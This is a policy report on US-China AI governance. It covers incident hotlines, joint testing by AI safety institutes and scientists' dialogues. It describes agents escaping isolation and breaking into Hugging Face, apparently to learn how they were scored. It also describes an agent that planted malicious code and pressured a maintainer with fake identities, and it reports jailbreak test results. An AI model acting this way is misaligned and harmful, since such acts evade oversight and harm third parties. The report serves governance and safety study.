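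The 1971 agreement applied to events that could create a risk of nuclear war. It would cover Al-Sayed's worst case, in which AI agents break into an adversary's infrastructure, or into military systems that also serve its nuclear forces. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, so such a warning might have to arrive within minutes. But the agreement would not cover a model spreading quietly through commercial computers, because military commanders would not mistake that for an attack.

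In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) prefers to compare AI risk to disease, and the existing rules for outbreaks suggest a usable trigger for notification. Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event if it meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread across borders, or it could lead to restrictions on trade or travel. Officials can disagree about whether an event meets these criteria, but they don't have to agree first on what national security means.

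Governments could alert each other even earlier, when they see signs that people are losing control of an AI system. *Ahead of Beijing*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a method for detecting such signs, adapted from the way intelligence agencies watch for a coming crisis. Institute staff and colleagues took the idea to meetings in Shanghai and Beijing. But a government that used these signs as triggers would have to tell a rival about its suspicions of its own companies, and some of those suspicions would turn out to be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which AI companies share information about threats, advises designers to define incident reporting precisely. That seems especially important when the reports go to a rival government.

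### Who sends it, and who has to answer

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body with a coordinating group and subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. It would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, agree on how to send alerts, and review incidents afterwards. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. That agreement has lasted, but China cancelled its meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two militaries therefore lacked this channel when a Chinese balloon appeared over the United States in early 2023. The meetings resumed in 2024.

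Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. This makes sense if the main fear is a clash between automated defences, where one country's system reacts to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the reaction for an attack. But finding the right people to connect may be difficult. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* notes that the United States has long avoided treating China's defence minister as a suitable counterpart for its own. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, according to AsiaOne, while the American government spreads the subject across several agencies. The Treasury runs the talks, but it seems poorly suited to house a duty officer who may need to understand a malfunctioning model at any hour.

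Military officers would also lack most of the information, because a company usually learns before the government does that its model has misbehaved, whereas a government knows where its own missiles are. Al-Sayed points out that American companies share models with the government voluntarily, and that some of the recent break-ins came to light only because the companies reported them. She thinks copying the nuclear centres would be pointless unless the state also regulates AI companies. Lim and Kok also say the plan lacks a key element, the private sector.

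Freeman's account of Chinese decision-making suggests separating the acknowledgement of a message from the explanation of an incident. A duty officer could confirm receipt within minutes without asking permission, and leaders could take longer over the substance. The health regulations already work roughly this way. When the World Health Organization asks a state about a reported outbreak, the state has 24 hours to send either a first reply or an acknowledgement. A similar rule would not have made China take the Pentagon's call in 2023, but it would have made the refusal a breach of an agreement.

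### What a notice says, and how to correct it

Jiang suggests that a message could tell the other government that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. In the first hour, the sender may know no more than that. Al-Sayed sees a further benefit in fixed short forms, because designing them would make governments work out technical and organisational questions in advance.

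The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, asks companies for much more. A report must cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and the corrective actions. Companies must report within two to 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is, and then send an update every four weeks until they have resolved it. This suits a regulator, but a government deciding whether it is under attack would need a much shorter message much sooner.

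The European Commission has also said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal doubts, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, that this principle will hold in practice. The US and China could easily adopt the same principle. In the EconoTimes report, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests they start by sharing limited technical information that reveals no sensitive details.

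However, a short message is easier to fake. A government could order an attack and then call it an accident. The receiver would have reason to doubt the explanation unless it could check something, such as whether the intrusion stopped when the sender claimed to have shut the system down. Technical evidence would make the warning more believable, but it would also make the message longer and reveal how the sender's systems work.

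A false alarm can occur even after a correct warning if the warning doesn't reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. The alarm went as far as President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before the Russians concluded that the rocket was harmless. An AI channel would therefore need to connect the duty officer to network defenders as well as political leaders.

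The sender may also be wrong. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026, the chatbot's false report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, and military aircraft were in the air before officials found the error. If Washington had sent Beijing a notice based on that report, it would have had to retract the notice within hours. If each message were marked as suspected, confirmed or withdrawn, retractions would be routine, and officials might worry less about sending a warning too early. They would still face the harder choice of whether to tell China about a near miss like this one, which it might never have known about, and the history of 1979 and 1983 suggests that they would not.

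### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a cybersecurity evaluation run by OpenAI. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation scored them. The US–China channel did not exist then, so what information the two countries would have shared through it is a matter of speculation.

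Whether a notice was due depends on the trigger. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, and Washington could reasonably have decided that the incident posed no threat to Chinese national security and so required no notice. The 1971 test would not have required one either, because the break-in was very unlikely to make China think it was under attack. The health regulations would have required a notice, because two yes answers to their questions are enough. Hundreds of agents acting together against an outside company was certainly unusual, and the effects could have crossed borders, since Chinese developers publish open-weight models on Hugging Face and people all over the world download files from it.

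Even with this deadline, Beijing would not have heard about the incident for days, and a group of agents can do a great deal in that time. If OpenAI had reported the incident to the US government two days after discovering it, the shortest limit in the European code, Beijing would have heard on the fifth day, because the health regulations give a state 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to send the notice. With the code's longest limit of 15 days, Beijing would have heard on the eighteenth. The delay could have been longer still, because the European code is not American law and these figures count from when the company noticed the problem rather than when it began.

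A useful first message could have been very short. The sender could have reported that AI agents being tested at an American company had entered another company's servers without permission, that no government agency had ordered it, and whether the agents were still running. The sender could also have included technical traces of the intrusion, such as the network addresses the agents had used, so that others could search for them. The message could have left the cause open and promised an update within a day.

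Washington would have had good reasons to withhold the rest. Until Hugging Face fixed the weakness the agents exploited, a description of it could have helped someone repeat the attack. Details of how the agents coordinated would have shown China something about an American model's abilities, and an account of how they escaped isolation would have exposed faults in OpenAI's security. OpenAI would probably have objected to sharing any of this with a government whose companies Washington accuses of copying American models.

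China could still have acted on the short message alone. Its network defenders could have searched their records for the same traces. Chinese developers with files on the platform could have checked them against their own copies for alterations. Officials could have asked Chinese companies whether agents in their own tests could reach the internet or each other. This last step would have been the most valuable for safety, and it would have required no secrets from OpenAI.

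None of this would have required China to trust Washington much, since searching one's own records is worth doing even if the warning leaves things out. The claim that no government had ordered the attack would have been harder to believe. The victim's identity helped, because an American agency had little reason to break into an American platform in this way. If the agents had entered a Chinese company instead, the same claim would have been far less convincing, and China would have wanted the kind of evidence that METR did not publish until the following month.

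### The PHP flaws

A different kind of warning was needed in October 2026, when security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, October 2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than website owners could install the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, December 2026). By 26 October attackers had got into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, October 2026).

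Neither government needed to explain its intentions in this case. Websites in both countries were vulnerable at the same time, and the public release of the fixes warned everyone at once. A private message between Washington and Beijing before the release, in either direction, would have been dangerous, because a description of an unrepaired flaw gives an attacker most of what they need. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the US government before announcing them in December raise the same difficulty.

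Chinese law makes early sharing even more awkward. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of discovering them, and American analysts suspect that China's intelligence services see the reports. Later that year, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, widely used open-source software, and told its maintainers abroad. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company because it had not also reported the flaw promptly to the government. The engineer's warning went directly to other specialists, without involving diplomats, and protected computers around the world.

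For shared flaws, then, a government channel would mostly help after the fix is out. Each side could tell the other which attacks it was seeing and confirm that the danger was real, which matters when thousands of organisations have to decide overnight whether to take their websites down. They could also promise not to exploit the flaw while repairs were under way. Each would find it very hard to check the other's promise, since both countries' intelligence agencies use such flaws.

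### Behaviour before an emergency

An emergency line does not by itself limit what either side builds. The Soviet Union had about 4,000 nuclear warheads when the hotline opened in 1963 and about 40,000 by 1986. Lonergan expects that the AI channel would likewise neither restrain innovation nor change the balance of power between the United States and China. Leaders might even accept more risk if they believed a quick message could clear up any accident, although there is little evidence either way from the nuclear record.

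One Cold War agreement did change what people did from day to day. In 1972, after years of dangerous manoeuvres and several collisions, the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other. Captains were no longer to simulate attacks on the other side's ships, for example. Officers from both navies met every year to review incidents, and the number of incidents fell sharply. Better relations in the early 1970s probably helped. But captains did give up a kind of harassment they had found useful, and they knew their superiors would hear about it if they resumed it.

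The 1998 maritime agreement between the United States and China provided for talks but set no rules like those in the navies' 1972 agreement, and it did not prevent the collision near Hainan three years later. The AI channel is more like the 1998 agreement. Godek and Elmgren's proposal for reviews after an incident would bring it somewhat closer to the 1972 model, but reviewers would still need a rule to judge a developer against, and the two countries have none. They could start with a narrow one, such as requiring developers to confirm that agents in a cybersecurity test cannot reach outside networks.

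The channel could also affect developers through domestic law. To warn China in time, the US government would need American companies to report incidents quickly, so the companies would need to keep good records of what their agents do and have someone who can recognise an incident. These measures would improve safety, but they would not show self-restraint unless a company also held back some of its work, for example by postponing a test until it had fixed the isolation of its test environment.

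Companies also have reasons not to report incidents. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). A company that expects its report to reach a court and a foreign government may look less hard for incidents. Confidential reporting would ease that fear, but it would also remove some of the embarrassment that might make a developer more careful. Under the European rule, a report is not an admission of guilt, so companies can report incidents while courts can still punish the underlying carelessness. A similar American rule would probably influence how OpenAI prepares its next test more than anything Bessent and He Lifeng could write into the channel.

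## The international network of AI testing institutes

A testing institute is a government body that evaluates AI models, often before their public release. Its staff might give a model hacking tasks to see how many it completes, or try to persuade it to help with a weapon despite its safeguards. A test can find a danger while the developer still has time to fix the model or withhold it, whereas an incident channel reports problems that have already happened. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and other governments soon followed.

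Most institutes have little power over the companies they test. Wählisch (2026) notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the British institute, UK AISI, can identify dangerous capabilities but cannot necessarily make a company strengthen its safeguards or delay a release. It sees unreleased models only because companies agree to show them. An institute that criticises a company too forcefully may therefore lose access to that company's next model.

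### Ten members, without China

The network grew out of a statement that governments signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was included, but Germany and Italy were not, although both had signed the statement, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. China did not join, although it had attended the first AI summit at Bletchley Park a year earlier, according to Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*.

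The members agreed to work together on safety research, best practices for testing, common ways of interpreting the results, and sharing information with more countries. They also agreed on some general qualities of a good risk assessment, such as reproducibility. Neither agreement required a member to tell the others what it had found in a company's model.

At the same meeting, the United States announced a separate taskforce to test models for national security risks. Its members were all American agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, and one of its aims was to stop adversaries from misusing American technology. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American testing institute, describes both the taskforce and the network in *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. The United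 States therefore planned from the start to work on methods with its partners and to do its most sensitive testing at home.

### Three joint exercises

The network ran three joint exercises in its first year.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Names withheld |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge | Harmful requests about privacy, crime and intellectual property, and attempts to bypass safeguards | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking |
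| Languages | English, with 14 languages in one test | 10 | 9 for fraud and leaks |
| Who ran the tests | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, with repeat runs by Australia and Japan | Singapore for fraud and leaks; Britain, the EU and Australia for hacking |

The first exercise used tests that were too easy for good models, because the three teams mainly wanted to know whether they would get the same results. On a set of primary-school maths problems, Singapore's team got a score of 89.9 per cent, the British 94.8 and the Americans 96.4, although all three had first shown the model eight worked examples. When they compared their code and the model's responses, they traced the gap to how each team's software picked out the final answer and how long a response it allowed. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise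 from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

The reading test produced a larger gap, this time without anyone making a mistake. The American team scored the model at 82.7, against 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. This difference would matter far more in a test of dangerous skills, where a team that put in less effort could mistake a capable model for a harmless one.

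In the second exercise, the members tested the safeguards of two models. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and counted a response as acceptable if it was relevant and did not help anyone do harm. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's responses and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round them. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreaks acceptably. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

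A third AI model also judged the responses, and it disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of them in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. The disagreements were most often over responses that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model being tested gave practical advice with some legal cautions, which the AI judge accepted but the human reviewer did not.

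Human reviewers were also an imperfect standard, since they sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Canada's team translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses by the laws and customs applying to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts then no longer worked as tests, because the requested activity was not a misuse in that setting.

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools. In the part on fraud and leaks, an agent passed if it refused a malicious request, ignored a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or dealt safely with a harmless but ambiguous task. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 per cent for one model and 23 per cent for the other. These results are much worse than February's, but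 the two exercises used different models and tasks. Some of the failures came from incompetence, as agents tested in English failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks.

The two AI judges disagreed with people even more often about agents, in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases on average, usually because they were too lenient. When an agent was told to move money out of stolen accounts, they classified the request as harmless.

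The hacking tests may also have underestimated the models because of faults in the test computers. According to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, the models ran into such faults on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. A more capable model would probably have found a way round them. Doubling the amount of text a model could generate in each attempt, however, led to almost no extra successes.

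The published participant lists for the second and third exercises include every member except the United States, which has most of the frontier developers. It therefore seems to have missed the two exercises that dealt most directly with safety.

### From safety to measurement

In 2025 the British and American institutes and the network itself all dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and asked it to improve the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards. In December, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations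 driven forward* attributed the change to the network's evolving priorities and announced that Britain would coordinate the network.

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them. They should set up the model to suit the test's purpose, check the transcripts for faults, and report each evaluation separately. Reports should make the main findings easy for a non-specialist to follow and state how uncertain those findings are. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures.

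Most of these points address something that had gone wrong in the joint exercises. For instance, the American and British scores on the reading test make sense only to someone who knows what each team was trying to measure.

The members left five questions open, including how much to share about tests that might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. Canada's institute later proposed sharing a test's purpose and method but withholding material such as data on biological weapons or details of successful jailbreaks.

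The network completed its first best-practice document around its meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document is meant for independent evaluators as well as governments and covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's best performance, and keeping logs that help find errors. The members plan to work on agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

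The US government says in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part in the network to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also says that CAISI will keep advocating for American interests there.

### China's counterpart

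China's closest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. Some members test models, but the association has mostly represented China in international discussions of AI safety.

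Since 2023, Chinese regulators have generally required companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public to complete a security assessment and register their models. UK AISI has no power to require this. Much of the Chinese assessment concerns forbidden content, including political speech, so it is not closely comparable to a British or American test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

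CAISI's testing of DeepSeek and Kimi models is the best-documented contact between American testers and Chinese AI. The testers did not need help from a Chinese institute because these models are open-weight. Chinese testers cannot do the same with the leading American models, whose developers do not release the weights.

The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described in November would need an institution on each side. CAISI is the obvious American choice. The Chinese association could discuss methods, but it would probably need a ministry's permission to pass on anything the state had learned about an unreleased model.

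### What a test before release can change

An institute learns much more from testing a company's unreleased model than members learn from each other in a joint exercise. It gets information about the model's capabilities, and sometimes its hazards, while the company can still act on the findings. The network's exercises mostly used models that anyone could already download, so their developers could no longer delay release. The network also published the results without identifying which model did worse, which spared the developers embarrassment. In the first exercise, the documented correction was to Singapore's test software.

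The American and British institutes first published results from parallel pre-release tests of a model in November 2024. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported that the institutes had separately run complementary tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. They gave Anthropic their findings, and Anthropic released the model on 22 October, a month before the network first met.

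Companies have since described changes they made after such tests. In September 2025 Anthropic said the two institutes had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works for many forbidden requests, and that it had restructured part of its safeguards in response. OpenAI said CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day. It also credited UK AISI with finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

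These are the companies' own accounts, but they are specific and quite believable. In each case the information came from an institute's direct work with the company rather than from the network. The companies also gave up little by acting on it. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to stop attackers from hijacking its product, and a one-day repair causes little delay.

The American government imposed more serious delays in June 2026. A Commerce Department directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the White House asked OpenAI to delay broadly releasing GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). OpenAI released it in stages instead. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that Anthropic's models returned only after weeks of negotiations.

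CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, may have contributed to these decisions. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 model assessments by May. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed that month to give it early access. But the public accounts do not show that a particular test caused either delay. The delays were not self-restraint either. The White House called participation voluntary, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the limited release was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

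American testing has become more secretive as the government has relied on it more. Trump signed an order in June that allows up to 30 days of voluntary federal vetting before a release. The White House settled the details in August but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported doubts about whether CAISI could keep sharing its findings with the public. If it can't, the network's other members will have less to learn from it.

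In September, Washington went further and asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to UK AISI until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The companies released the models, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, on 22 September. British testers could still examine the public versions, but customers would already have been exposed to any serious flaw the testers found.

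The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers so that it could first make sure American systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is a reasonable concern if a model can find flaws in those systems. Britain coordinates the network and is probably America's closest partner in testing, but its membership did not protect its access. Washington reversed the request within about three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). It would presumably be far more reluctant to show China an unreleased model.

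Institutes have been more open about their own accidents. In July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took unauthorised actions on the internet. One tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the agent internet access without actively monitoring it. Wählisch credits UK AISI with disclosing the episode and setting out to change how it tests. Because the disclosure was public, a Chinese laboratory could use it to check its own precautions as easily as a member of the network could.

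### Neutral measurement, or a retreat

There is a good case for concentrating on measurement, because two governments can disagree about how dangerous AI is and still agree on how to count the hacking tasks a model completes. The 2024 exercise showed why this is useful even among friendly countries. Three teams got different scores from the same model and could explain the differences once they compared their work. If American and Chinese testers disagreed about a model's hacking skills, a common method would help them tell whether the dispute was about the model or the test. Bucknall and colleagues also consider shared protocols among the safer areas for rivals to cooperate on.

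Developers cannot tell from a measurement alone when to stop. Suppose two institutes agree that a model can complete 70 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. A developer still has to decide whether that is too high for release, and the network's published points of agreement do not include a limit. In 2024 the members said they wanted a shared scientific basis for assessing risk, but by February 2026 they had not agreed on whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the capability could lead to harm. Critics can fairly call that a retreat. Wählisch sees the American institute's new mission as a warning that a government can redirect an institute's research whenever it likes.

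Most of what the network gave up in December 2025 was probably an ambition it had not yet acted on. Under its old name, it never set a limit on what developers could release. Its first exercise was on school maths, though later ones on fraud and hacking were closer to real dangers.

The claim to neutrality is weaker. Chinese officials are unlikely to regard the network's methods as merely technical, given CAISI's stated aim of countering authoritarian influence. Cai Cuihong's objection to assessment frameworks defined by the United States alone would apply nearly as well to one that ten governments wrote without China. The United States and China would also struggle to agree on a test of harmful speech, given how much trouble Canada had with Cantonese prompts about far less political subjects.

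An American and a Chinese team could avoid most of these problems by repeating the 2024 exercise. Each would run the same open-weight model on a few harmless benchmarks, and they would then compare code until they understood why their scores differed. Neither would have to reveal anything about an unreleased model or accept the other's view of what is dangerous. The exercise would not lead any developer to restrain itself, but it would help the two teams interpret each other's results in later, more important tests.

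## Scientists' dialogues and international forums that include China

China does not belong to the network of testing institutes, so its researchers mostly discuss AI safety with Western colleagues at unofficial dialogues and conferences. Its government also takes part in wider forums, including those of the United Nations. People at these meetings discuss dangers and sometimes safety methods, but they rarely share anything that either AI power considers secret. Few of them can decide whether a company trains or releases a model.

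### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. They were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The series has had five meetings, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

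| Meeting | What the scientists asked for |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global work on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five "red lines" that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety checks aimed at AI that deceives its makers, and red lines that outsiders can verify |
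| London, 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Beijing meeting produced the most specific limits, which appear in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under the statement, an AI system should be capable of replicating or upgrading itself only if people have expressly agreed to it and take part. No system should unduly increase its own power or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. No system should be able to carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other red lines.

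Three of these limits concern what a system can do, so a developer could cross them before anyone was harmed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 may have shown the ability that the cyberattack limit describes, even if the break-in caused no serious losses. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-6 about two months later.

The signatories also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and to close their markets to developers from countries that did not enforce the red lines. They asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. There is no public evidence that any frontier developer has adopted that figure.

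Some of the signatories worked for developers, though signing a scientists' statement does not bind the signatory's employer. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed in Venice and Shanghai, and a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun signed in Shanghai.

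The scientists have had unusually good access to the Chinese government. After agreeing on the red lines in Beijing, they presented them to senior officials and company heads, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). That is the organisers' account, and enthusiasm at a meeting is weak evidence of support. After the Venice meeting, Ya-Qin Zhang went further, saying in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the IDAIS statements when writing policies and regulations. This is plausible, but Zhang helped found the series and did not name a rule that it had changed.

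The Shanghai AI Laboratory provides somewhat better evidence of influence. Some of its researchers signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, and the laboratory now assesses models against red lines, which mark intolerable risks, and "yellow lines", which give early warning. The risks it assesses include self-replication, deception and cyberattacks, which are also on the Beijing list. But Western companies had been developing similar thresholds, so the laboratory could have taken the idea from them. These assessments amount to self-restraint only if the laboratory holds back models that fail them.

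At the London meeting, the scientists warned that people with very little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. Governments were already willing to discuss this kind of danger, since Bessent had said that official talks in May aimed to address the spread of powerful models to non-state actors. Guarding against it also requires less of the leading developers than the Beijing limits did, because a company can strengthen its safeguards against criminals and still train the most capable model it can.

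### Scholars and former officials

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue on AI in national security is older and narrower than IDAIS. It began in October 2019 and had held nine rounds by February 2024, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). Two private foundations fund the meetings, which take place in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Brookings attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than trust, since both countries worry that AI could draw them into a conflict neither wants.

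The teams have written parallel glossaries of AI terms, according to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*. These are useful because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official who proposes talks on it could mean preventing accidents, stopping attackers, or both. Duty officers on both sides of an incident channel would also need to understand its terms in the same way.

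The teams also agreed to stress human control over nuclear decisions, which Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024. The American team may have taken this position from existing US policy, since Colin Kahl, who was leading the team in January 2025 (Brookings, 2025), had been the Pentagon's policy chief when the United States adopted the same position in 2022. The dialogue could have mattered more in Beijing, where it gave Chinese experts several years to consider the idea before their government had to take a position. Nobody has published evidence that China dropped a plan to automate such decisions.

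Several other groups hold similar meetings. In May 2024, while American and Chinese officials were holding their first AI talks in Geneva, experts from both countries with close government ties were discussing AI in Thailand, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR) has run a dialogue on the digital economy since 2019. Admiral Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, leads its American team, and companies send representatives.

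Another dialogue concerns biology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association have issued a joint statement calling for cooperation to stop non-state actors from misusing biotechnology. They also want joint international assessments of new biological risks, including those that AI creates. As with the other dialogues, no state or developer is known to have cancelled or delayed anything because of these meetings, though a government could have done so without outsiders being able to tell.

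### What Pugwash achieved

The Pugwash conferences are usually cited as the precedent for such meetings. They began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. American and Soviet scientists kept meeting through the worst years of the Cold War, and many of them had advised their governments on weapons. A Chinese physicist, Zhou Peiyuan, attended the first conference, but Chinese scientists stopped coming in the early 1960s and did not return until the 1980s.

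In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed a way to check a ban on nuclear tests. Sealed automatic instruments, or "black boxes", would record earthquakes inside each country, so that fewer foreign inspectors would have to visit. In December Khrushchev offered Kennedy a few of these boxes and two or three inspections a year. The United States wanted at least seven inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed in 1963 did not cover underground tests, so it needed neither the boxes nor the inspectors, and both countries went on testing underground for decades. The scientists' idea reached the top of the Soviet government within months, but it did not settle the dispute.

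The case for Pugwash's influence is stronger on missile defence. At a conference in Udaipur in January 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Soviet scientists and their government were sceptical. When McNamara made the same argument to Kosygin in June 1967, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. Yet in 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which both countries gave up defences they could have built and limited themselves to two defended sites each.

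Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Pugwash and a smaller Soviet-American study group that grew out of it helped bring about this change. Soviet scientists came to accept the American argument and carried it to their leaders. Sceptics point out that the Soviet missile defence system around Moscow worked poorly and that the US Senate narrowly approved an American one in August 1969, which gave Soviet leaders a good reason to limit both. These explanations are compatible, since an argument Soviet leaders had heard for years may have become persuasive once the United States had a programme to trade away.

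Historians also disagree about how independent the scientists at the Pugwash conferences were. Soviet authorities chose which Soviet scientists could attend, and Western governments at first suspected the conferences of serving Soviet propaganda. Later, officials on both sides found the conferences a convenient way to try out ideas. That probably increased the scientists' influence, but it also makes their views harder to separate from those of their governments. The Nobel committee nonetheless awarded Pugwash and its co-founder Joseph Rotblat the Peace Prize in 1995.

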